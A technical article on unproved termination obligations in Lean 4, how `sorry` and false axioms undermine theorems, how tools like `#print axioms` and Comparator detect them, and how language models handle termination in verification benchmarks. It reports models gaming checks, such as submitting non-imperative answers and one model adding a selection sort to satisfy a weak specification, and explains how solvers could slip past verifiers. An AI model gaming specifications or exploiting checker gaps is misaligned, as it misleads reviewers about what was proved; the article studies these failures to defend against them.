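If we write `decreasing_by sorry` under the original `div`, which has the zero test, Lean issues the same warning as for `badDiv`, and theorems about the function depend on the same axiom. But here the obligation is true, and `omega` could prove it. Every theorem we prove from the function's equation or its induction principle is conditional on the obligation, and becomes unconditional, with no change to the theorem, as soon as someone replaces `sorry` with `omega`. Even the function stays the same, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as definitionally equal. In Hernández's experiment, replacing a correct termination proof with `sorry` stopped `decide` from working, but the statement `decide` had proved was still true.

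People often write `sorry` because they can't prove the goal Lean shows them, and that goal may be false even though the function terminates. In *Question about decreasing_by's hypotheses*, casenc (2025) was searching for a Pythagorean triple whose numbers add up to 1000. The helper function counts `a` down to 0, then reduces `b` by 1 and restarts `a` at 999. The measure `a + 1000 * b` is a good choice because it falls by exactly 1 at each call, for example from 5000 when a = 0 and b = 5 to 4999 when a = 999 and b = 4.

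However, the code matched on the pair `(a, b)` and not on `a` and `b` separately, so the context didn't contain the fact that `b` was `b' + 1`. One of the goals was essentially

999 + 1000 · b′ < a + 1000 · b

for numbers `b` and `b'` with no connection between them. This is false for a = b = 0. casenc closed both goals with `sorry` and asked for help.

Völker (2026), in *decreasing_by in monadic context?*, had a similar problem with a function that applies a parser repeatedly. The recursive call is on `r`, the input left over by the parser. Völker was confident that `r` is always shorter than the original input, but in the goal `r` was an unconstrained list.

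Strictly speaking, casenc and Völker used `sorry` to assume false statements. The damage is limited because each false statement is inside the function's definition. Later proofs normally use the defining equation and the induction principle, and both are correct if the function terminates. So a theorem about casenc's function would still hold after the repair, which is to match on `a` and `b` directly. To repair Völker's function, the parser probably needs to return its result with a proof that the remaining input is shorter, as in the subtype version of McCarthy's 91 function. A badly chosen measure can also produce a false obligation for a function that terminates. If we had given `search` the measure `start`, the obligation would have been `start + 1 < start`, but the function would still have stopped at `stop`.

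A named axiom that states such a goal is worse than `sorry` because every later proof can use the false statement by name.

No better measure or added hypothesis can prove that `badDiv` terminates, because the function itself loops. This affects even sensible theorems about it, such as `badDiv n k * k ≤ n` for positive `k`. We can prove this one by ordinary strong induction, without considering a zero divisor. But Lean would also accept a proof of its negation, so Lean's acceptance of our proof isn't evidence that the theorem is true. To get that evidence, we would have to change the function and check the proof again.

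### An obligation nobody can settle

Sometimes we can't tell which situation we are in. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 10, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture, from 1937, claims that every positive number eventually reaches 1. Here is a function that counts the steps:

```lean
def step (x : Nat) : Nat :=
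  if x % 2 = 0 then x / 2 else 3 * x + 1

def Calls (y x : Nat) : Prop := 1 < x ∧ y = step x

axiom collatz : WellFounded Calls

def count (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then 0 else 1 + count (step n)
termination_by collatz.wrap n
decreasing_by
  show 1 < n ∧ step n = step n
  exact ⟨by omega, rfl⟩
```

`Calls` is the relation between the argument of a recursive call and the argument of the function that makes it. It is well-founded exactly if every sequence gets down to 1, so the axiom `collatz` is the Collatz conjecture in another form. The `decreasing_by` proof is trivial because all of the difficulty is in the axiom. (With the simpler `termination_by n` and `decreasing_by sorry`, we would be assuming `3 * n + 1 < n` for odd numbers, which is false whatever the status of the conjecture.)

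Functional induction along `count` now proves that every positive number reaches 1. If `n` is 1, it is already there. Otherwise, the induction hypothesis says that `step n` reaches 1, so `n` does too. This only derives the conjecture from itself, so the problem remains open.

If the conjecture is true, every theorem proved about `count` holds. If some number m never reaches 1, the defining equation is contradictory, because unfolding it t times shows that `count m` is at least t, for every t. This would happen whether the sequence from m entered a cycle or grew endlessly. Deriving `False` from the axiom would require a counterexample, and nobody has found one.

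*Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) still presents the problem as easy to state and hard to prove. Partial results, such as Terence Tao's from 2019 about "almost all" numbers, don't amount to a proof, as Exame's *O 'meme' matemático que já consumiu gerações de pesquisadores* (2026) notes. ProofAtlas, a site for mathematics by AI agents, lists a manuscript that claims a positive fraction of all numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. The manuscript has a Lean formalization and is still under review. Results like these don't justify the axiom, since a single exception would make it false. A `sorry`-free Lean "disproof" also appeared in July 2026, but it exploited a kernel bug, according to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) fixed the bug three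 days later.

Some theorems about `count` are true either way. The sequence above shows that 10 takes six steps, so `count 10 = 6` doesn't depend on what happens to other numbers. Lean still records `collatz` as a dependency of this theorem, because the definition of `count` uses it.

### Preconditions

None of these functions needs an unproved assumption. For division, we can make the missing fact a parameter:

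```lean
def posDiv (n k : Nat) (hk : 0 < k) : Nat :=
  if n < k then 0
  else 1 + posDiv (n - k) k hk
termination_by n
```

The body is the same as in `badDiv`, but the obligation's context now contains `0 < k`, so Lean proves `n - k < n` automatically. The caller must prove that the divisor is positive, as in `posDiv 7 2 (by decide)`. At run time, `posDiv` does the same work as `badDiv`.

The dangerous equation hasn't disappeared. For a divisor of 0 we can still derive

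posDiv n 0 h = 1 + posDiv n 0 h,

but only if we have a proof `h` of `0 < 0`. Since there isn't one, the equation does no harm. Nobody can make the program loop either, unless they use `sorry` or a false axiom to get past the precondition.

The original `div` instead avoids the problem by returning 0 when the divisor is 0. Callers then don't have to prove anything, but some theorems still need the divisor to be positive, such as the upper bound on `n` in the previous section, which assumes `0 < k`. With `posDiv`, callers must prove this condition at every call, which can be tedious if the divisor comes from a long computation.

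A parameter is also the cleanest way to handle the Collatz function. If `count` takes a proof of `WellFounded Calls` as an argument, we can drop the axiom, and the conjecture becomes an explicit hypothesis of our theorems. We can weaken this hypothesis by requiring only that the particular `n` be accessible under `Calls`. For 10, we can prove accessibility by following the sequence down to 1, and then `count 10 = 6` no longer depends on the conjecture.

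The function could also return an `Option`:

```lean
def countOpt (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then some 0
  else do
    let s ← countOpt (step n)
    some (1 + s)
partial_fixpoint
```

Lean accepts this without any assumption about Collatz. As with `f91Opt`, the value is `none` wherever the recursion doesn't end. We can prove other things about the function without knowing whether that ever happens.

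### Is it a minor gap?

A `sorry` in a termination proof can be less serious than one in the main theorem. The program is the same with or without the termination proof, and it often obviously terminates. For `div` with its zero test, the missing proof is one line, and filling it in changes nothing else.

But a person now judges that the function terminates, and a termination proof would often have caught the case that people overlook. `badDiv` returns the right answer for every positive divisor, so a programmer could test it for a long time without noticing the problem, whereas trying to prove `n - k < n` reveals it immediately.

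A better argument for leniency is that termination and correctness are separate questions, and we might reasonably want to know only that the program's answer is right if it gives one. `partial_fixpoint` with an `Option` result lets us prove that kind of statement without an unproved assumption. `decreasing_by sorry` doesn't, because theorems in Lean are about total functions. `loop_seven` therefore means that the result of `loop` is 7, not that it is 7 if `loop` returns.

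The obligation for `badDiv` is false only for a zero divisor, but assuming it also affects theorems that have nothing to do with division by zero. `badDiv_hundred` is about dividing 7 by 2, and we could prove in the same way that 2 equals 3. Those who regard every downstream theorem as void are right that Lean's acceptance doesn't show a theorem is true while the assumption remains, whether the obligation is true, false or unsettled. They would be wrong to conclude that the work is lost. A careful proof about positive divisors contains a sound argument, and so may large parts of a development that rests on `badDiv`.

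To find out which parts, we can restore the zero test or add the precondition, remove the `sorry`, and have Lean recheck everything. Some proofs that didn't rely on the contradiction will need small changes, such as an extra case for `k = 0`. `badDiv_exact` and `badDiv_hundred` can't be repaired, because they relied on the contradiction, which is now gone.

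## How can an unproved termination obligation be detected?

The quickest way to detect an unproved termination obligation is to have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. The example below makes the same true statement about three versions of division. `div` has a real termination proof, `badDiv` has a `sorry` in place of one, and `badDivAx` has a termination proof that uses the false axiom `sub_smaller`.

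```lean
theorem div_seven      : div 7 2 = 3      := by cbv
theorem badDiv_seven   : badDiv 7 2 = 3   := by cbv
theorem badDivAx_seven : badDivAx 7 2 = 3 := by cbv

#print axioms div_seven
#print axioms badDiv_seven
#print axioms badDivAx_seven
```

The output should look like this:

```
'div_seven' depends on axioms:
  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
'badDiv_seven' depends on axioms:
  [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
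'badDivAx_seven' depends on axioms:
  [propext, sub_smaller, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These lists are predictions, not recorded Lean output. A proof may need only some of the three standard axioms, and which ones it needs can change between Lean versions. But `sorryAx` must appear in the second list and `sub_smaller` in the third.

### How Lean compiles the list

`#print axioms` visits every constant in a theorem's statement and proof, then every constant in the definitions of those, and so on, and reports each axiom it finds. The definition of `badDiv` contains its termination proof, because the elaborator puts that proof next to the recursive call. The command therefore reports `sorryAx` for any theorem that mentions `badDiv`, even `badDiv 7 2 = badDiv 7 2` proved by `rfl`.

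The three standard axioms are harmless. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient. If `sorryAx` appears, something is missing. To find out where, we can run `#print axioms` on each function in the theorem's statement. If `#print axioms badDiv` lists `sorryAx`, the gap is in `badDiv` or in something it uses. If none of the functions' lists include `sorryAx`, the gap is in the proof of the theorem.

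The list also doesn't show whether the unproved obligation is true, because `sorry` produces the same entry either way. For a named axiom, we can display the claim with `#check sub_smaller`.

### Axioms from compiled code

A theorem proved with `native_decide` has further axioms in its list. Up to Lean 4.28, the entry to look for was `Lean.trustCompiler`. The Lean Language Reference explains that since version 4.29, Lean creates a separate axiom for each computation it accepts from compiled code. If a theorem `bigSum` uses `native_decide` once, the axiom is called `bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1`, and `#check` shows its exact statement.

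Because of the new names, a script that rejects only `sorryAx` and `Lean.trustCompiler` would accept the proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The security company had found a string-slicing function whose compiled code didn't match its logical definition. When asked for a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the logical version returned the empty string and the compiled version returned the whole string. `native_decide` could therefore prove that the slice wasn't empty, which contradicts the logical definition, and Fermat's theorem follows from the contradiction. The editor showed blue check marks next to the theorem, and its axiom list contained the three standard axioms and `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`.

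It is safer to use an allow-list, which accepts the three standard axioms and rejects everything else. Lean can repeat such a check on every build:

```lean
/--
info: 'div_seven' depends on axioms:
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
-/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms div_seven
```

`#guard_msgs` reports an error if the actual message differs from the one in the comment. The Lean Language Reference recommends this check as protection against library updates that silently introduce a new axiom.

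### Comparing the checks

Suppose somebody else sends us a theorem about division. It might depend on `badDiv`, defined in a file that it imports, or on `badDivAx`. Its author might have used Lean's programming facilities to register the theorem without sending the proof to the kernel. Or the author might have redefined `div`:

```lean
def div (n k : Nat) : Nat := 0

theorem div_mul_le (n k : Nat) : div n k * k ≤ n := by
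  simp [div]
```

This proof is complete and uses no suspicious axiom, but the theorem is no longer about division. The common checks differ in which of these problems they catch:

| Check | `badDiv` in an import | `badDivAx` | Proof that skipped the kernel | Redefined `div` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings | only when Lean compiles that file | no | no | no |
| Text search for "sorry" | only if it covers that file | no | no | no |
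| Allow-list of axioms | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kernel replay alone | no | no | yes | no |
| Statement comparison, with an allow-list and replay | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Lean attaches its warning only to `badDiv`, and a file can suppress even that with a `#guard_msgs` setting that drops warnings. `lake build` may also succeed without compiling the file, and so without showing the warning, if the project's main file doesn't import it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks whether the main file imports the one with the theorem.

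A text search for `sorry` matches comments and unrelated drafts, and it can miss unproved obligations. It misses `decreasing_by admit`, although the tactic `admit` does the same as `sorry`. It also misses a termination proof that fails with an error, because Lean itself fills the hole with `sorryAx` and goes on to the next declaration. In that case the error message reveals the failure if somebody reads it.

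Kernel replay means that a separate program reads the compiled files and sends every declaration through the kernel again. This catches theorems that somebody added behind the kernel's back. The manual calls the tool `lean4checker`, but Reservoir's *Deprecated* notice for it explains that Lean has included it as `leanchecker` since version 4.28. (Reservoir is the package index for Lean.) The command is

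```
lake env leanchecker --fresh MyModule
```

where `--fresh` makes it check the imports as well. Replay accepts `badDiv` without complaint, since `sorryAx` is an axiom like any other and the definition that uses it has the right type. Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*, accordingly asked a project with hundreds of thousands of Lean results whether it looked for `sorryAx` in addition to running the checker. Rute also wanted to know whether all those results were really in the files that the checker read.

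The redefined `div` shows why we need a trusted copy of the statement. The Lean project's tool for this, described in Reservoir's *Comparator* page, takes two files. We write the first, the challenge, which contains our definitions and the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The other party supplies the second, the solution. Comparator then works through these steps:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the solution can't tamper with the computer, and exports their declarations.
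2. It checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files. The redefined `div` fails here.
3. It checks the theorem's axioms against an allow-list, `permitted_axioms`.
4. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if we wish, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

The manual presents its advice in the same order, from check marks through `#print axioms` and replay to Comparator. It describes the check marks as sufficient for everyday work and recommends Comparator only for proofs that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. For a forgotten termination proof in one's own code, `#print axioms` is enough, provided one runs it on the right declarations.

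### A function that no theorem mentions

A program can run functions that none of its theorems are about:

```lean
def toTen (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n = 10 then 0 else 1 + toTen (n + 1)
termination_by n
decreasing_by sorry

def main : IO Unit := do
  IO.println s!"quotient: {div 7 2}"
  IO.println s!"steps to ten: {toTen 12}"
```

`toTen 12` counts upwards from 12 and never reaches 10, so the program can't finish. But the theorems about `div` don't mention `toTen`, and their axiom lists show no problem. Comparator wouldn't detect the problem either, because its guarantee covers only the theorems in its configuration file.

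`#print axioms` works on definitions as well as theorems. Here, `#print axioms main` lists `sorryAx` because `main` calls `toTen`. We should therefore check a program's entry point along with its theorems. A library has no single entry point, so we can check every definition. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, another tool that compares a submission with a trusted file, does this automatically.

Even a clean list for `main` doesn't cover everything that runs. If somebody marks `toTen` as `partial`, there is no `sorry` to find, and the search can't follow the calls in its body because the function is opaque in the logic. The attributes `implemented_by` and `extern` have a similar effect, because they tell the compiler to run other code in place of the definition, and `#print axioms` examines only the definition.

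SafeVerify rejects any definition marked `partial` or `unsafe`, but it doesn't check for `implemented_by` or `extern`. Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* can check for all four. It works without a trusted file but, according to its documentation, can't guarantee soundness. Rejecting every `partial` definition is too strict for many programs, such as a server that is supposed to run forever.

The code outside the theorems can also contain ordinary bugs. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports on automated tests of lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. Its archive parser took a size from the ZIP file and tried to read that many bytes without checking it, so an attacker could make the parser fail with a crafted file. The tests also found a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, which a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger. Neither bug would appear in an axiom list.

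### A specification that already contains `sorry`

The opposite problem arises when the person who sets the task has left a termination proof out:

```lean
def quot (n k : Nat) : Nat :=
  if k = 0 then 0
  else if n < k then 0
  else 1 + quot (n - k) k
termination_by n
decreasing_by sorry

theorem quot_le (n k : Nat) : quot n k ≤ n := sorry
```

The solver is meant to replace the second `sorry`; the first was left by omission. Even a complete proof of `quot_le` will have `sorryAx` in its axiom list, because the statement mentions `quot`, which depends on the first `sorry`. Every solution therefore fails under the usual allow-list, but if we add `sorryAx` to the list, the unsolved file passes too. This happens in practice, for example in the AI benchmark AlgoVeri, which the next section discusses.

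Tools that compare files also have trouble with this. SafeVerify normally requires supplied definitions to stay unchanged, but it exempts any that depend on `sorry`, on the assumption that the solver is meant to fill them in. The `sorry` under `quot` is only in the termination proof, but the exemption still lets the solver replace the whole function. A solver could define `quot n k` as 0 and prove the theorem in one line. The exemption also covers complete functions that call `quot`, since they depend on `sorry` too.

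Comparator has the opposite problem. It requires `quot` to be the same in both files, so replacing the `sorry` with `omega` may fail the comparison, while leaving it in fails the allow-list check. Whoever sets the task can declare `quot` a "definition hole", which the solver may fill, but Comparator then checks only its name, type and similar details. According to Comparator's documentation, such solutions always need an additional reviewer.

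The best repair is to prove the obligation in the trusted file. For `quot`, this means replacing the first `sorry` with `omega`. The judge can make this change even after the solutions have arrived, because proofs that use the function's equations or its induction principle still work afterwards. We then recheck the solutions against the repaired file with the normal allow-list.

If the obligation is too hard to prove, the judge can state it as a named axiom and allow that axiom while still rejecting `sorryAx`. This separates the supplied assumption from any gap the solver leaves. The approach is reasonable for an assumption such as `collatz`, which may well be true, but not for a false axiom such as `sub_smaller`, which would let a solver prove anything without leaving a gap.

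A tool could also search for `sorryAx` without looking inside the supplied functions. It would catch a solver who writes `sorry` and would be easy to apply to a large collection of tasks. But `badDiv_hundred`, the proof that 7 divided by 2 is 100, would pass, because the only `sorry` it depends on is in `badDiv`. Such a tool is safe only if the supplied obligations are true, which someone has to establish separately.

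### What a clean axiom list can't show

A list with only the standard axioms doesn't prove that the compiled program terminates. The function `down` from an earlier section should have such a list, but its compiled program should never return.

The list also does not show that the kernel is free of bugs. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues in September 2026 that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel, where a cache could make the result of an equality check depend on earlier checks, and a faulty test for propositions let a proof extract data that the logic should have made inaccessible. The third was in the runtime, where an overflowing reference counter could corrupt the kernel's memory.

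Each of the three could lead to a proof of `False`, but only from deliberately constructed input. Lean (2026) had already released the fixes in version 4.33.1 on August 21. Nanoda caught both exploits that used the faulty cache, but it accepted the bogus proof that relied on the faulty test for propositions, so running two kernels wouldn't have detected it.

A bug from July 2026 was also exploitable through Comparator. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Lean (2026) reports that Ramana Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers responded by adding more checks to the kernel and encouraging others to write independent kernels. Lean (2026) lists nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn alongside the official kernel, and anyone can submit another to Lean's public "arena".

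The largest test of this approach so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports. The proof was too long for any human to read. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the statement was the one already in Mathlib, Comparator confirmed that the proof matched it, and the axiom list contained only the standard three. All the kernels accepted the proof, and nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

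## What happens to termination obligations when a language model writes the code?

A language model that writes a recursive function in Lean faces the same termination check as a human programmer. It can prove the obligation, close it with `sorry`, or write the program so that little is left to prove. In published examples, models mostly take the last approach. It is hard to tell how often models fail on termination, because the main benchmark results only count whole tasks as solved or unsolved.

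### Where the benchmarks put the precondition

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 programming problems to Lean. For each problem, the model must first write a formal specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden, human-written one. It must then write an implementation and prove that it satisfies the hidden specification.

The implementation prompt includes an instruction to try to write code whose termination Lean can verify automatically, for example by using `match` or library functions such as `Int.lcm`. This is good advice because `match` often makes structural recursion possible, and a library function has already passed the termination check.

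The prompts for the two proofs forbid `sorry`, but the implementation prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't. A termination proof belongs to the implementation, so the prompts don't rule out `decreasing_by sorry`. The paper relies on Lean's type checker and doesn't mention checking the axioms.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, score 189 tasks, using tests for the code and the Lean compiler for the proofs. In their format, the function takes a proof of its precondition as a parameter. Their sample task removes the element at position `k` from an array, and the function receives a proof that `k` is a valid position. A division task in the same format could look like this:

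```lean
def div_pre (n k : Nat) : Prop := 0 < k

def vdiv (n k : Nat) (h_precond : div_pre n k) : Nat :=
  if n < k then 0
  else 1 + vdiv (n - k) k h_precond
termination_by n
decreasing_by
  have hk : 0 < k := h_precond
  omega
```

This is `posDiv` with different names, so the termination proof can use the precondition.

CLEVER instead puts preconditions inside the specification, in the form "if n > 0, then the result has this property", and the function takes only the data. The sample Lean task in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is similar. The task is to add two numbers given as lists of bits. The theorem assumes that both lists contain only zeros and ones, but the function takes any two lists of integers.

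This can make an easy obligation unprovable. Suppose the task is to divide `n` by a positive `k`, and the model writes the obvious recursion. In VERINA's format, `omega` can finish the termination proof. In the other two formats the same code is `badDiv`, and the obligation is false for `k = 0`. The model then has to add a test for zero, even though the correctness theorem doesn't cover that case.

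### Checking only what the model wrote

Bursuc and colleagues use the word "vericoding" for generating formally verified code from a formal specification. Their benchmark has tasks in Lean and in the verification languages Dafny and Verus. The model fills marked gaps in a file. A script scans the model's output for ways around the proof checker, such as `sorry`, and then Lean checks the complete file. If either step fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again. It has five attempts for most tasks and ten for a difficult set about arithmetic on large numbers.

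The script scans only the model's text, so a `sorry` that came with the task wouldn't count against the model. AlgoVeri needs some way to separate supplied code from the model's, because its supplied definitions have `sorry` in their termination proofs. Like any check that skips the supplied functions, the scan is safe only if those functions' termination obligations are true.

The sample task also shows how much the obligation depends on the language. It includes a helper function that converts a list of bits to a number. The Lean version matches on the list and calls itself on the tail, so it is structurally recursive and needs no measure. The Verus version calls itself on a slice of the sequence and needs an explicit `decreases v.len()`.

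At least one of the tested models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The results give little reason to blame termination for the low figure in Lean, since the Verus prompt asks for a measure on loops and models still did better there. Bursuc and colleagues suspect the main reason is that models have mostly learned Lean from mathematics and not from program verification. The tasks also differ somewhat between languages.

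### An open problem behind a `sorry`

The CLEVER paper itself contains a termination proof by `sorry`. The task is to find the n-th prime number that is also a Fibonacci number. With shorter names, the authors' function is essentially this:

```lean
def primeFib (n i : Nat) : Nat :=
  if Nat.Prime (Nat.fib i) then
    if n = 1 ∨ n = 0 then Nat.fib i
    else primeFib (n - 1) (i + 1)
  else primeFib n (i + 1)
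termination_by n
decreasing_by
  · sorry
  · sorry
```

The function goes through the Fibonacci numbers and reduces `n` whenever it finds a prime. According to a comment in the original code, the termination proof is an open problem. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers, and if there are only finitely many, the search can run forever.

But neither `sorry` stands for that open problem. The first obligation is `n - 1 < n`, where `n` is neither 0 nor 1, and `omega` can prove it. The second is `n < n`, because the last line passes `n` unchanged. This is false whether or not there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. Assuming only the open conjecture would require a relation between successive calls, like `Calls` in the Collatz example.

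The mistake matters because Lean also generates an induction principle for `primeFib`, and a short induction over the three branches then proves that `primeFib 1 i` is a prime Fibonacci number at least as large as the i-th Fibonacci number. Since this holds for every `i`, there would be infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers, which is an open problem that becomes easy to prove here because of the `sorry`.

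The benchmark's specification requires a correct answer for every positive `n`, so any complete solution would have to settle the open problem. A checker that did not detect the `sorry` could count the task as solved.

Thakur and colleagues suggest fuel and approximate answers for such problems. Their example of fuel is a polynomial root search that stops after at most a million steps. This makes termination easy to prove but the correctness theorem harder. If the fuel runs out, the function returns its latest guess, so someone has to prove that this never happens or that the guess is good enough.

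Their sketch also has a bug that a termination proof wouldn't catch. It stops when the polynomial's value, rather than its absolute value, is at most 0.000001. For the polynomial x − 3, it starts at x = 1, computes −2, and returns 1 as the root.

### A termination clause that every function satisfies

Each CLEVER specification has a part with the comment "program termination". It has the form

∃ result, f x = result ∧ spec result.

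In words, there is a result that equals f x and satisfies the specification. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, point out that the first half is trivial. It has the same one-line proof for every Lean function:

```lean
theorem exists_result {α β : Type} (f : α → β) (x : α) :
    ∃ r, f x = r :=
  ⟨f x, rfl⟩
```

We can prove that some result equals `f x` by giving `f x` itself as the result. This always works because every function in Lean's logic has a value for every input. For example, we can prove that some result equals `badDiv 7 0`, although the compiled program crashes on those inputs. The same proof works for a `partial` function that never returns.

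Gloeckle and colleagues call the clause unnecessary because Lean has already checked that the function terminates. That is true of an ordinary definition with a complete termination proof. If the proof is missing, the clause doesn't help either, because it is provable anyway. We can remove it without changing what the specification requires:

```lean
theorem clause_redundant {α β : Type}
    (f : α → β) (x : α) (spec : β → Prop) :
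    (∃ r, f x = r ∧ spec r) ↔ spec (f x) := by
  simp
```

The redundancy adds only a few proof steps, but the label can mislead. One of CLEVER's sample answers for models includes the trivial clause in its specification, on the grounds that the program obviously terminates but it is still better to mention this.

To make a nontrivial claim about termination, the specification needs a function whose value can show that the recursion didn't end. `countOpt` from the Collatz example returns an `Option`, and `∃ r, countOpt n = some r` is true exactly when the sequence starting at `n` reaches 1.

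### Why loops need a measure

Gloeckle and colleagues translated CLEVER and VERINA into tasks for imperative programs, which use loops and variables that change. The programs are written in Velvet, a language embedded in Lean with Dafny-like syntax. The model writes the code, an invariant for each loop (a statement that is true before every iteration), and a measure after the keyword `decreasing`. Velvet turns these into proof obligations. The automatic solver cvc5 tries them first, and the model proves the rest in Lean.

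Under the usual rule for reasoning about loops, if the loop's body preserves the invariant, we may conclude that the invariant is true and the loop's condition is false when the loop ends. This doesn't guarantee that the loop ends, so we also need the measure.

Here is division as a Velvet method, an untested example in the syntax of WybeCoder's prompt:

```lean
method loopDiv (n : Nat) (k : Nat) return (q : Nat)
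  require 0 < k
  ensures q * k ≤ n
  ensures n < (q + 1) * k
  do
    let mut r := n
    let mut count := 0
    while k ≤ r
      invariant count * k + r = n
      decreasing r
    do
      r := r - k
      count := count + 1
    return count
```

Suppose we delete the line `require 0 < k` and call the method with `k = 0`. The condition `0 ≤ r` is always true, so the loop never ends. The second `ensures` line now claims that `n < 0`. The loop rule would still let us prove this, because it would let us assume that the condition is false after the loop. Then `r` would be less than 0, which is impossible, and any claim follows from an impossible assumption.

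The line `decreasing r` prevents this. It requires a proof that `r - k < r` in every iteration, which becomes `r < r` when `k = 0`. Lean imposes the same obligation on `badDiv`.

A theorem about what happens if a loop ends can be valid even when the loop doesn't end. Verification that leaves out termination establishes partial correctness. WybeCoder's files contain an option that selects total correctness, which includes termination.

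The final prompt requires a `decreasing` measure for every loop. Gloeckle and colleagues added this instruction while improving the prompt, which suggests that models had been leaving the measure out. The prompt also forbids recursive methods, and it forbids `sorry` on the grounds that unsolved goals are better. Its sample programs end with `#print axioms`.

That last command is useful, but the setup isn't designed to keep its list to the three standard axioms. The prompt recommends `native_decide` as a faster version of `decide`, and the files turn on the `auto.smt.trust` option. The name suggests that Lean accepts cvc5's answer without a proof that the kernel can check. If so, a termination result from cvc5 is only as reliable as cvc5 and the translation of the goal.

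### How models make the obligation easy

The simplest way to avoid a termination proof is to call a library function. For example, one VERINA task is to count the numbers in an array that are below a threshold. A model can do this with a single call to `foldl`, which goes through the array and counts the matches, so the model writes no recursion or loop that it would have to justify.

Gloeckle and colleagues wanted to test imperative programming, so they considered answers that weren't really imperative a form of cheating. With their multi-agent system, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the VERINA tasks when such answers counted, and 51.9% after they added a second model to reject them. The difference shows how much easier the tasks are without loops, but it isn't due to termination alone, since a loop needs an invariant as well as a termination measure.

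Structural recursion is another way out. CLEVER includes a problem about multiplying the factorials of all numbers from 1 to n, and the paper prints a solution with a complete proof. Slightly rewritten, the function is:

```lean
def factProd : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 1
  | k + 1 => factProd k * (k + 1).factorial
```

Lean accepts this function without a measure. Claude 3.7, with the help of a proof-search program, found a 35-line correctness proof that rewrites with the function's equations.

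Models also add counters. GPT-5 had to write a loop that decides whether a positive number `n` is a power of two. The loop starts with `p = 1` and doubles `p` as long as `p < n`. It terminates without a counter, and `n - p` would be a valid measure. But GPT-5 added a counter `i`, let the loop run only while `i` is also less than `n`, and used `n - i` as the measure. According to a comment in its code, the bound gives a simple decreasing measure.

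The counter serves as fuel, which makes the termination proof slightly easier but, as usual, adds a step to the correctness proof. The loop can now stop because the counter has reached `n`, so the correctness proof has to show that `p` is at least `n` in that case too. Since `p` is 2ⁱ, this requires n ≤ 2ⁿ, which GPT-5 proved by induction as a separate lemma.

A sample program in the WybeCoder prompt computes the integer square root of `x` by increasing `i` as long as `i * i ≤ x`. Its termination measure is `x + 1 - i` because the more obvious `x - i` doesn't always decrease. When `x = 1`, `i` goes from 0 to 1 to 2, so `x - i` goes from 1 to 0 and then stays at 0, because subtraction on the natural numbers can't go below zero. In the same run, `x + 1 - i` goes from 2 to 1 to 0.

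### A larger program

The largest program in the WybeCoder paper is a version of heapsort, a sorting algorithm that arranges an array as a tree in which each element is at least as large as its children. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code and proofs, about 2,000 lines, with 357 agents working on parts of the task. People wrote the specifications of the three main procedures with help from a language model.

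The program uses loops where a textbook might use recursion. One loop moves an element down the tree until it is in the right place. In each iteration, the program either moves from position `idx` to one of its children or sets a variable called `done` to true. The model chose this measure:

heapSize − idx + (if done then 0 else 1)

A child always has a larger position than its parent, so moving down reduces the first part of the measure. In the last iteration, `idx` may stay the same, and then the measure decreases only because `done` becomes true and the second part drops from 1 to 0.

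Agents also had to prove some termination obligations by hand. In another program, a loop removes the first element of a list in each iteration, and the measure is the list's length. The model's proof takes only a few lines and has two cases. The empty case is impossible because the loop would have stopped, and in the nonempty case the rest of the list is one element shorter.

For heapsort, the harder problem was the specification. An earlier specification for moving an element down the tree didn't require the rest of the array to stay unchanged. The model couldn't prove that the array was sorted at the end, so it added a selection sort to the program. The result satisfied the specification and all its loops terminated, but it was no longer a proper heapsort. A person noticed this and corrected the specification.

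Velvet had only limited support for recursion, so Gloeckle and colleagues asked for loops in the more advanced sorting algorithms. The system failed on a recursive version of quicksort, but the paper doesn't report whether termination was the reason.

### How often does termination fail?

The main results of these benchmarks don't separate termination failures from other errors, but they do put an upper limit on the number of tasks that fail because of termination. A function doesn't compile if Lean can't verify that it terminates, so that number can't exceed the number of tasks without an acceptable implementation.

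For CLEVER, each model had ten minutes per task and could retry. An implementation counted as acceptable if it compiled and passed a few tests. These are the results without the proof-search program, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks out of 161:

| Model | Acceptable implementation | Proved correct | Upper limit for termination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 110 | 1 | 51 |
| o4-mini | 134 | 3 | 27 |
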